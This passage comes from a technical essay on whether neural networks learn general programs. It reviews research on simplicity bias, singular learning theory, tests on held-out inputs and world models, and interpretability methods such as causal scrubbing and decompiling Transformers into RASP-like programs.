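- **Remember the pool.** Give each stored w a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w · xᵢ)²/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and average the stored values with these weights.
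- **Ridge regression.** Calculate w from the examples with a standard formula that needs no pool. For a single number w with a typical size of 1, the formula is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²).

Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the examples are (1, 5) and (2, 10). The first method puts almost all its weight on w = 3 and predicts 9 for x = 3. Ridge regression gives w = 25/5.25 = 4.76 and predicts 14.3, close to the correct answer of 15.

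With a small pool, the Transformers behaved like the first method and failed on new tasks. With a large enough pool, they behaved like ridge regression and succeeded on tasks outside it. This resembles the critical dataset size, since there is more to remember as the pool grows, while the formula stays the same. But the first method gives the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, so networks with a large pool generalised by falling short of the best solution for their training distribution. Low training loss therefore cannot be the whole reason they used the general method.

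Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied task pools of intermediate size in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their networks first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in the tasks in the pool. This is the reverse of grokking, because the general method came first and further training replaced it.

### Simplicity in the map from weights to functions

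Simple functions may also have an advantage before training starts. Suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits, and a function needs particular values for only 100 of them. The other 900 can take any value, so at least a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of all weight settings compute this function. For a function that needs 300 particular bits, the fraction may be only 2⁻³⁰⁰. Random weights would then produce the simpler function far more often, much as Solomonoff induction assigns higher prior probability to shorter programs.

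Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using fully connected networks and true-or-false functions of seven bits. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured its complexity by how much a Lempel–Ziv method, similar to those used in file compression, could shorten the string.

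Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost certain to be complicated. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights have a bias towards simple functions strong enough to cancel out the greater number of complicated ones. They combined this bias with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data, and accurately predicted which functions trained networks would learn. When the initial weights came from a range that makes the network respond chaotically to small changes in its input, the bias was weaker and the networks generalised less well on simple targets.

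That last comparison is the best evidence that the bias matters, because it changes the bias while keeping the same kind of network and task. However, the problems were very small and the networks were not Transformers. Sampling random weights measures only how common each function is, so the comparison with trained networks is essential.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested Transformers in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* by measuring sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Sensitivity is 0 for a function that always gives the same answer, 1.5 for a majority vote of three bits, and n, the maximum, for parity on n bits.

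Transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. Both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the Transformers ended training with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. On functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, Transformers generalised almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

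Low sensitivity and having a short program are different kinds of simplicity. Parity has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity. Transformers have difficulty learning it, which is consistent with a bias toward low sensitivity. This bias seems to help when the rule depends on a few bits, but it can steer training away from a short rule that depends on all of them.

### Singular learning theory

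Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a way to measure the advantage of solutions that tolerate changes to their weights. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. When λ is smaller, more of the surrounding weights have almost the same loss as the solution.

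If the loss rises as w₁² + w₂² around its minimum, the good weights form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises only as w₁², the good weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In general, λ is at most half the number of weights, and degeneracy can make it much smaller.

The theory is about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. After n examples, weights in a region contribute substantially to its probability if their average loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ). The total probability of the region is then proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is the average loss at the minimum. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

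F ≈ n·L + λ·log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. If two solutions have the same loss but learning coefficients that differ by 1, the one with the smaller coefficient is roughly 1,000 times as probable after 1,000 examples, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

When the losses differ, the preferred solution can change as data accumulates. Suppose a specialised solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a general solution's, and its learning coefficient is 20 higher. The general solution has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, at about 20,000 examples. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off like this to explain why their networks abandoned ridge regression, and their estimates of how the learning coefficient changed during training supported the explanation. It relies on an unproven analogy between further training and further data.

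### Turing machines as points in a continuous space

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) addresses the representation problem for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A Turing machine's code is a table of instructions. For each combination of current symbol and state, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move.

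Murfet and Troiani replace each part of an instruction with probabilities. An instruction to move right might become "right 98% of the time, left 1% and stay 1%". A second machine runs the code and draws a new sample each time it reads an uncertain part. The probabilities can vary smoothly, so these probabilistic codes form a continuous space in which every ordinary program is a single point.

They then prove that the shape of the loss around a correct program depends on which reading errors would change its output. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single error of type i can spoil the answer on input x. For a polynomial H that behaves like the loss near the program, the curvature is

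½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over inputs of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x).

If two parts of a program handle separate groups of inputs, then on any input at least one of gᵢ and gⱼ is zero, so the corresponding curvature is zero. A branch in the program therefore produces a pattern of zeros in the curvature.

One worked example is a machine that accepts a string if it contains an A. It moves right past each B, and on finding an A it switches to an accepting state and stays there. With three tape symbols and two states, the machine can make 30 kinds of error, each corresponding to a direction. When it runs for two steps on each of six short inputs, 24 of these errors never change the output if they occur alone. For example, writing the wrong symbol after finding the first A is harmless because the machine has already switched to the accepting state. The 24 corresponding directions have no curvature, and neither do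 two combinations of the remaining six, which leaves curvature in only four of the 30 dimensions.

Error correction also limits how large the learning coefficient can be in a restricted model, where only chosen kinds of error can occur. If there are d kinds and the program still gives the right output despite any C errors, then λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)). When only the 24 harmless kinds can occur, C is 1 and the limit is 6, compared with 12 without error correction. The limit of 6 does not apply when all 30 kinds can occur. It also does not prove that adding error correction to a program lowers its coefficient, since the coefficient depends on which errors the model allows.

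These results bear on Artemy's argument that only the input-output function matters. Two programs can compute the same function but have different learning coefficients. Bayesian learning then favours the program with the smaller coefficient, which need not be the shorter one. Unused parts of the code often add degeneracy, which partly links the coefficient to program length.

The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the code. If the machine looks up the result of part of a program in a table instead of running that part, the geometry does not reflect that part's structure. Murfet and Troiani do not claim that their construction is the only reasonable one.

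For neural networks, the link between geometry and internal structure is a hypothesis. Nobody has proved that a Transformer's learning coefficient identifies the program it runs. The free-energy formula also describes how probability is distributed over all possible weights when there is plenty of data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. The formula could therefore explain why a program would be favored over other solutions once training reaches it, but not how training finds it.

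### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent usually finds well-organised programs. It compares two kinds of network that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display what any neuron computes as an image.

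The first kind of network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train the second kind to reproduce the finished pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the internals were very different. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, neurons reflected the symmetry of the face, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers call this disorder a fractured entangled representation, because the network splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate.

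The experiment shows that gradient descent can match an output without finding a well-organised solution, even when one exists. It is weaker evidence about why networks generalise, because the training data was one complete picture and there were no held-out pictures on which a reusable description of a face would have lowered the loss. In Varma and colleagues' theory, memorisation loses its advantage as the number of examples grows, so training on a single picture would do little to discourage it. The evolved networks were also produced by people selecting many intermediate pictures, so the contrast may be due as much to those changing goals as to the search method.

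Changing one weight at a time can also miss a program that is spread over many neurons. For example, no single weight sets the modulus in the modular addition network, so Nanda and colleagues had to look for waves across whole matrices. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have fractured representations, and that this makes them worse at generalising and at continuing to learn, but their experiments on single pictures cannot establish either claim.

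## Can tests on new inputs show that a program was learned?

Most claims that a network has learned a rule rest on its answers to inputs outside its training data. Anyone can run these tests on any model, since they need no access to the weights, but different tests rule out different explanations. A good score on a random sample of held-out inputs mainly rules out a lookup table. Harder tests leave part of the rule out of the training data, or check whether the model treats equivalent inputs alike. Length generalisation, covered earlier, is another such test.

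### Rare failures that a random sample misses

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, which are Transformers with a restricted design that lets researchers print their computation as Python code. The residual stream holds named variables. Each attention head uses an explicit matching rule to copy a value from one position or add up the values from several, and each MLP layer works as a lookup table. The model starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices, and training gradually sharpens each mixture until one choice remains.

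In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested these models on nine tasks. In the histogram task, the answer at each position is the number of times its value occurs in the input, so [1, 5, 1, 2] gives [2, 1, 2, 1]. One program answered every input in its random test sample correctly. But when given seven copies of 4, an input whose length and symbols were allowed in training, it returned 6 at every position instead of 7.

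The printed code showed the cause. An attention head correctly counted seven 4s, but the last step could only output the labels one to six. Those labels came from the training data, which had no example with a count of seven. Seven values drawn at random from six symbols all match only once in 46,656 draws on average.

This task is small enough to check completely, since there are only 335,922 strings of one to seven values from six symbols. Lee and colleagues ran all of them through a second model with the same design but different random starting weights. It got 42 wrong: all six inputs in which a value occurs seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which a value occurs six times. The second model had a label for six, so a missing label cannot explain those 36 failures.

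If we test this model on 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random, the probability of missing every failure is

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The model would get a perfect score on about 78% of such tests. We would need a sample of about 24,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The Occam bound doesn't rule out such failures either, because it limits only the average error rate. A model can have an average error rate of 0.0125%, as this one does, and still fail on almost every input of one kind.

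Lee and colleagues then retrained the model from five sets of starting weights, with many more large counts in the training data. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 inputs. The architecture could therefore represent a correct solution, and training could produce one once the data covered the rare cases.

The same approach worked less well for sorting. The first sorting program selected also scored perfectly on its random sample, but it turned six copies of 3 into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. A procedure that only rearranges values could not introduce a 1. Five models with ordinary training failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs, and only one of about 30 retraining runs produced a model with no errors.

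### Partial credit

Earlier work on Transformer Programs reported token accuracy, the share of individual output symbols that are right. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was right.

| Task | Token accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Adding numbers, with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by how often they occur | 82.89% | 16.45% |
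| Adding numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

A gap between the token score and whole-answer accuracy is unavoidable when answers have several symbols. If a model gets each of seven symbols right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only about 48% of the time. In the ranking and addition tasks, the token score also counted correct predictions of filler symbols in unused positions.

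The addition models also show that a model can get most whole answers right by relying on something other than the printed program. Partway through training, one model still used mixtures of choices and got 90.5% of whole answers right. When Lee and colleagues converted the same weights into Python, which forces a single choice at each point, the program got only 14.16% right, so most of the model's success depended on the mixtures.

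A model printed as code can still be complicated. The ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined have 96 learned attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], one program returned [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. It had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the scores for second place were 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The count changed them to 7.310 and 14.353, so the program put 4 in second place as well as first. The program looks more like a combination of many weighted pieces of evidence than a short ranking procedure, although the researchers did not work out the full algorithm.

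### Withholding part of a rule

A random test sample usually resembles the training data, so a model may do well on it just by interpolating. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes a test in which interpolating from the training examples gives the wrong answer. Small two-layer Transformers had to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called XOR, has eight input patterns, from 000 to 111. Gray withheld the correct output for one pattern by leaving the cells with that pattern out of the loss.

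Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, which should give 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. If w(d) is the weight given to a pattern that differs in d cells, the wrong answer leads the vote by

3w(1) − 3w(2) + w(3).

This can't be negative if closer patterns get at least as much weight as more distant ones, so the right answer never wins. Gray proved related results for several standard methods that predict from stored examples, including Gaussian processes.

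The Transformer could still learn the missing output because it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next step. A wrong value for 111 at one step led to wrong values for nearby cells at the next, and many of those cells did count towards the loss. Gray used an equation solver to confirm that two steps of visible cells contain enough information to determine the hidden values, but one step doesn't.

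A run counted as a success if it got at least 70% of the withheld cells right. After 50 epochs, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. Gray then trained new networks for the other six patterns for 220 epochs, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded, some with perfect accuracy. Every run succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three of ten did for 000 and four of ten for 111.

These results rule out interpolation between the raw inputs, but the paper's title is stronger than the evidence. The networks never received the missing output directly, but the training data contained its effects. In a control with a more complicated five-cell rule, networks that predicted only one step never recovered the withheld outputs. Their average accuracy was 63.1%, about what they would have scored by always giving the most common withheld output. A preference for simple rules was therefore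 not enough to recover the outputs in that case. It might be enough for the much simpler XOR rule, which the control did not test.

A small lookup table could also pass the test. Gray proved that a single Transformer layer can compute any rule of this kind using eight neurons that each detect one pattern. These neurons form a table with eight entries that the network reuses at every cell, and the indirect training signal could fill in the eighth entry. Gray also fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two successful models and found the structure of XOR. But a polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any eight outputs exactly, so the fit shows which function the models compute but not the steps they use. Gray accepts this and claims only that the models compute XOR.

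A second experiment used seven operations on whole numbers, such as XOR and shifting binary digits left. The network received numbers linked by two operations in a row, and had to identify the operations and apply them to a new case. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. Accuracy on the withheld pairs averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, while the best similarity method never exceeded 18.2%. However, a simple program that estimated a table for each operation from the training data and then tried every pair scored at least 99% on the seven pairs reported, so the networks had found only part of the solution that their data supported.

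### Are the held-out items new?

A combination of familiar operations is a new test only if the training data doesn't contain the same rule in another form. In the addition table, a simple case of this problem is having 20 + 50 in the training data and 50 + 20 in the test.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) found a much larger overlap in a set of coloured-grid puzzles. One network received examples of a transformation and sent a message of eight symbols. A second network used the message to transform a new grid. The transformations came from a library of 30 operations, such as rotating the grid, pushing everything to one side or replacing one colour with another. Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations from training.

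During training, a common form of data augmentation rotated or reflected each puzzle at random and permuted its colours. Suppose the training set contains "push everything up, then change green to yellow", and the test set contains "push everything left, then change red to blue". A quarter turn and a change of colours make the two identical, so the networks may already have trained on the supposedly new rule. In general, training on a program P also covers

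s T P T⁻¹ s⁻¹,

where T is a rotation or reflection and s is a permutation of the colours. Reading from the right, this undoes the changes, applies P and makes the changes again.

Capone compared every withheld program with every training program under all of these changes. Only 6 of the 212 pairs and 100 of the 300 triples were new. The comparison used 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones. Two programs that agree on all of these might still differ on another grid, so the number of new programs could be slightly higher. Even the six new pairs appeared as consecutive steps in training triples.

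On the 100 new triples, the networks got the whole grid right 19.1% of the time with the better of two training methods for sending symbols, compared with 72.3% on single operations. When Capone trained a new receiving network on messages shuffled between puzzles, it solved only 0.4% of the new triples, so the ordinary networks transmitted something useful about unfamiliar combinations. These networks were not standard language models, so their scores are weak evidence about Transformers in general. The overlap is a problem for any experiment with augmented data, because a network that stored a separate solution for each trained transformation could have passed most of the test on pairs.

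### Do equivalent histories lead to the same predictions?

A driver with a map can plan the rest of a journey from the car's position and destination, whatever route the car has taken so far. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to test Transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

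The researchers trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. All of them did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes for new combinations of start and destination were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

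A high rate of legal moves can be easy to achieve. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A model that always gives every column the same probability keeps no record of the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore introduced two stricter tests. The compression test gives the model two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test gives the model two different situations and checks whether it finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. For this test, precision is the share of the model's proposed differences that are real, and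 recall is the share of real differences that the model finds.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced each of the model's turns with a random legal turn 10% of the time, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The models trained on shortest routes almost always failed, although at least 96% of their routes were valid without these detours.

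Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

The compression test is so strict that a pair of routes scores zero if a continuation has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that it learned half the map, and 74% of its routes were still valid when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. The other two models' recall is low partly because their training data contained few of the roundabout routes that the test counts as legal. But this can't explain why the model trained on the shortest routes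 failed at compression. The shortest way to finish a journey depends only on the current position and the destination, so treating two equivalent histories differently wouldn't have helped that model predict its training data.

Training data also mattered for the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored similarly on older tests. In a separate test of language models, GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every fully specified seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it but scored only 0.21 on compression.

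### Does a model of orbits use the law of gravity?

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a Transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

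A model with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On held-out solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The model was then trained further on small new tasks. If it predicts orbits by calculating forces, it should need few examples to learn to output those forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

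The researchers also trained the model to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

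A more general version of the test doesn't require a particular formula. The researchers generate many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. They train the model on each dataset and check whether it gives the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a Transformer that had already learned to play legal Othello moves scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 scored by a Transformer with no previous training.

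Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. Their Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing these boards, so a model could contain a compact procedure for finding legal moves and still fail a test based on the full board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure on orbits came largely from the training setup. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an embedding that started out random, so it had to learn which intervals were next to each other. The best linear readout of these embeddings accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, which the paper suggests was too imprecise for calculating distances. However, the model might have stored positions in a form that a linear readout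 misses.

They gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They report that networks that could use many earlier positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, while networks restricted to the most recent positions formed representations of Newtonian forces.

The physics makes this plausible. For a short time step h, Newton's law gives

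r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) − h²GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The last term comes from the force of gravity. A network that has only the last two positions needs to calculate this term or something equivalent, while a network with a longer history can work out the shape of the ellipse and continue along it.

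The reply doesn't fully account for the earlier result. The dataset Liu, Sanborn and colleagues introduced for continuous coordinates has a single planet and a fixed value of GM, so a network doesn't need to learn how the force depends on mass. In half of the earlier model's sequences, the positions were six months apart. For Earth this is half an orbit, far too long for the formula above, so fitting an ellipse would have been more practical. Vafa and colleagues found similar results when every sequence used the same interval.

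The orbit results are therefore good evidence that the original model didn't have a force law that further training could easily use. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that it relied on piecemeal heuristics, because the odd formulas describe the model's force predictions after further training, not how it originally predicted orbits. A network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses could have learned a program and have a very low held-out loss, yet still fail the test.

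### Why behaviour cannot identify the procedure

Each test makes some explanations much less likely, but other procedures could still pass.

| Test | A pass counts against | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out inputs | A lookup table of training examples | Interpolation, heuristics or a program with rare errors |
| Every input within a limit | Any procedure that makes errors within that limit | A complete table or any correct procedure |
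| A withheld part of a rule | Interpolation between raw inputs | A small table completed from indirect evidence |
| Combinations checked for novelty | A stored solution for each trained transformation | Heuristics that also cover the new combinations |
| Equivalent histories | Heuristics that depend on irrelevant details of the history | Any procedure that tracks the same state |
| Adaptation to a new task | Representations that don't suit the new task | Different programs that share useful representations |

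Even a complete set of correct answers only identifies the function a network computes, not how it computes it. For addition modulo 113, the table and the rule give the same answers. A network may be too small to store a full table for a larger task, but several programs can still give the same answers. For example, fitting an ellipse and calculating forces both predict the orbit of a single planet. Adaptation tests provide slightly more evidence, because networks with identical outputs can respond differently to additional training. But how well a network adapts also depends on the new task and the training method, so a failure to adapt doesn't reveal which procedure the network used before.

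Errors are often more informative than correct answers, but they can have several causes too. When the histogram program returned six for seven copies of 4, someone who saw only the output might have concluded that it could not count past six. The printed code showed that it had counted all seven copies but had no label for that number.

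## Can a program be read out of the weights and checked?

Lee and colleagues could trace the histogram error to a missing label because their models were designed to be printed as code. An ordinary Transformer comes only with weights. To test whether it runs a program, researchers propose one, change a value inside the network, and compare the new output with the program's output after the same change. Nanda and colleagues made this kind of causal intervention when they deleted frequencies from the modular addition network. Deleting a part can show that it matters, but swapping a value between two inputs is a sharper test because the proposed program determines exactly what the new answer should be.

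### Swapping one value between two inputs

Suppose a Transformer reads three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher proposes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at b's position can depend on a and b but not on c. The researcher suggests that this vector holds s after the first layer.

To test this, the researcher runs the network on 2, 3, 4, which gives 9, and on 6, 1, 8, which gives 15. The researcher then runs it on 2, 3, 4 again, but replaces the vector at b's position with the one from the 6, 1, 8 run.

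| Output after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 11 | The vector supplies a + b, so the network adds 7 and 4 |
| 7 | The vector supplies only b, so the network adds 2, 1 and 4 |
| 9 | Later layers don't use this vector |

One swap could give 11 by luck, so the usual score is the share of ordered input pairs for which the network's output matches the program's. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million such pairs. The score should be compared with a baseline, because a vector that the network ignores would still score 6.7%, which is how often two inputs have the same a + b. A vector that supplies only b would score 10%.

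Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has added a and b by this point. The swap would also give 11 if the vector held the two digits separately and a later layer added them. A failed swap is ambiguous too, because it could result from the swap itself. After the swap, the network has a 2 at a's position and a vector computed from 6 and 1 at b's position. No real input produces this combination, so the network may respond badly just because the state is unfamiliar.

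### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this test into a definition in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Let h be a place in the network N, and s the variable in the program P that is supposed to correspond to it. For an input x and another input x′, the definition requires

N(x; h ← h(x′)) = P(x; s ← s(x′)).

The left side is the network's output on x when h takes the value it has on x′, and the right side is the program's output after the same swap. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the equation holds for every pair of inputs and every choice of one or more program variables to swap. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how many match.

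Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by changing whatever should not affect the answer if the hypothesis is right. In the example, the hypothesis is that the vector at b's position matters only through a + b. For the input 2, 3, 4, the researcher can replace this vector with one from any input whose first two digits add up to 5, such as 4, 1, 9. The hypothesis also implies that the last position takes nothing directly from a's position, so the researcher replaces whatever it reads there with a value from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still 9.

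The score compares losses. If the network's loss is 0.1, its loss with all the relevant values randomised is 2.5, and its loss after scrubbing is 0.58, the hypothesis recovers (2.5 − 0.58)/(2.5 − 0.1), or 80%, of the performance. But a hypothesis that everything in the network matters leaves nothing to replace and recovers 100%. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis rules out a lot.

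Both methods check a program that somebody has already thought of, so later researchers have tried to automate the search for one.

### Rewriting a Transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do the reverse of Tracr by turning a Transformer trained in the ordinary way into a program. They write the program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a new dialect in which "select" gives each pair of positions a score and "aggregate" turns the scores into weights, as a real attention head does.

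The first stage rewrites the network without trying to understand it. The residual stream is a running total, so the contributions to it can be kept apart as separate variables. At the input there are only two, the token and its position, each written as a list with a single 1. In an alphabet of a, b and c, the token b is [0, 1, 0]. The vector x that enters the first layer is then

x = E·token + P·pos,

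where E and P are the network's embedding matrices for tokens and positions.

An attention head computes the score between a query position i and a key position j as xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, where Q and K are weight matrices. Substituting the formula for x splits this score into four terms, one of which is

tokenᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tokenⱼ.

The matrix in brackets is a table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token, so a person can look up how strongly an "a" attends to a "b". The other three terms give similar tables for token-position, position-token and position-position pairs. The size of these tables depends on the vocabulary and the maximum input length. The network's own vectors might have 64 or 256 entries, and a reader usually can't interpret a single entry.

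Layer normalisation gets in the way of this separation. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by fixed numbers. They prove that if this doesn't change the network's outputs, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network, and they show how to calculate that program from the weights.

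The exact program is far too long to read. For a network with four layers and four heads in each, it has 16,201,616 lines. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000, because each head makes its own version of every existing variable and treating the inputs to the MLP layer separately doubles the total. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads has a line for every pair of variables, which accounts for 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of the lines.

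### Cutting the program down

The second stage prunes this program. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each part and train the gates so that as many as possible shut while the output stays close to the original network's. They replace each removed part with a constant. They prune in groups at first, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

They then try to replace what is left with operations from a small library. An attention table with high scores only on its diagonal becomes "key equals query", and the same table shifted by one becomes "key is one position before query". An MLP layer might become "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits a table, they look for one with few non-zero entries, all whole numbers, to replace it. If nothing fits an MLP operation, they feed it sample inputs and examine the results by hand.

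They judge whether a program is faithful by comparing it with the network rather than with the correct answers, so the program has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, and they keep the shortest one that does.

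### The copying program

One of the extracted programs copies a string in which no letter repeats. The network reads a start marker, the string and a separator, then writes the string again one letter at a time. The program has these steps:

1. At each position, fetch the token one position back.
2. Find the position whose previous token is the same as the current token.
3. Fetch the token at that position and output it.

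Suppose the string is "dacb" and the network has already written "da".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | d | a | c | b | separator | d | a |
| Previous token | none | start | d | a | c | b | separator | d |

The current token, at position 8, is "a". Only position 4 has "a" as its previous token, and the token there is "c", so the network writes "c" next. A special case for the separator produces the first letter. After the last letter, no letter is left to fetch, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copying.

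Researchers call this pattern an induction head, and it also occurs in large language models. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that a Transformer would use it to copy strings that contain no repeats.

The program needs only one line to copy the letter, wherever the letter is and however long the string is. A circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections, would need a connection from every position where the letter could be, so a longer string would need a larger circuit.

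The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines. It averages the tokens so far, which for "pepper" gives 1/2 for p, 1/3 for e and 1/6 for r, and uses these shares directly as scores for the output. It is simpler than the RASP-L program that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand, which counts at every position and then searches for the highest count. Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer network and from the four-layer network whose exact translation had over 16 million lines.

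Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far and compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After "((()", these are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The program allows another opening bracket if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start marker's share. Here 2/5 is less than 4/5, so it does. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share always equals that of a single token, whatever the length of the sequence.

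### Which networks could be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs up to about length 50 and tested them at lengths 51 to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on longer inputs, and for some tasks they also examined other networks. In the formal language tasks, where a fixed rule defines a set of strings, the network had to list every token that could come next.

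| Type of task | Did any network generalise to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

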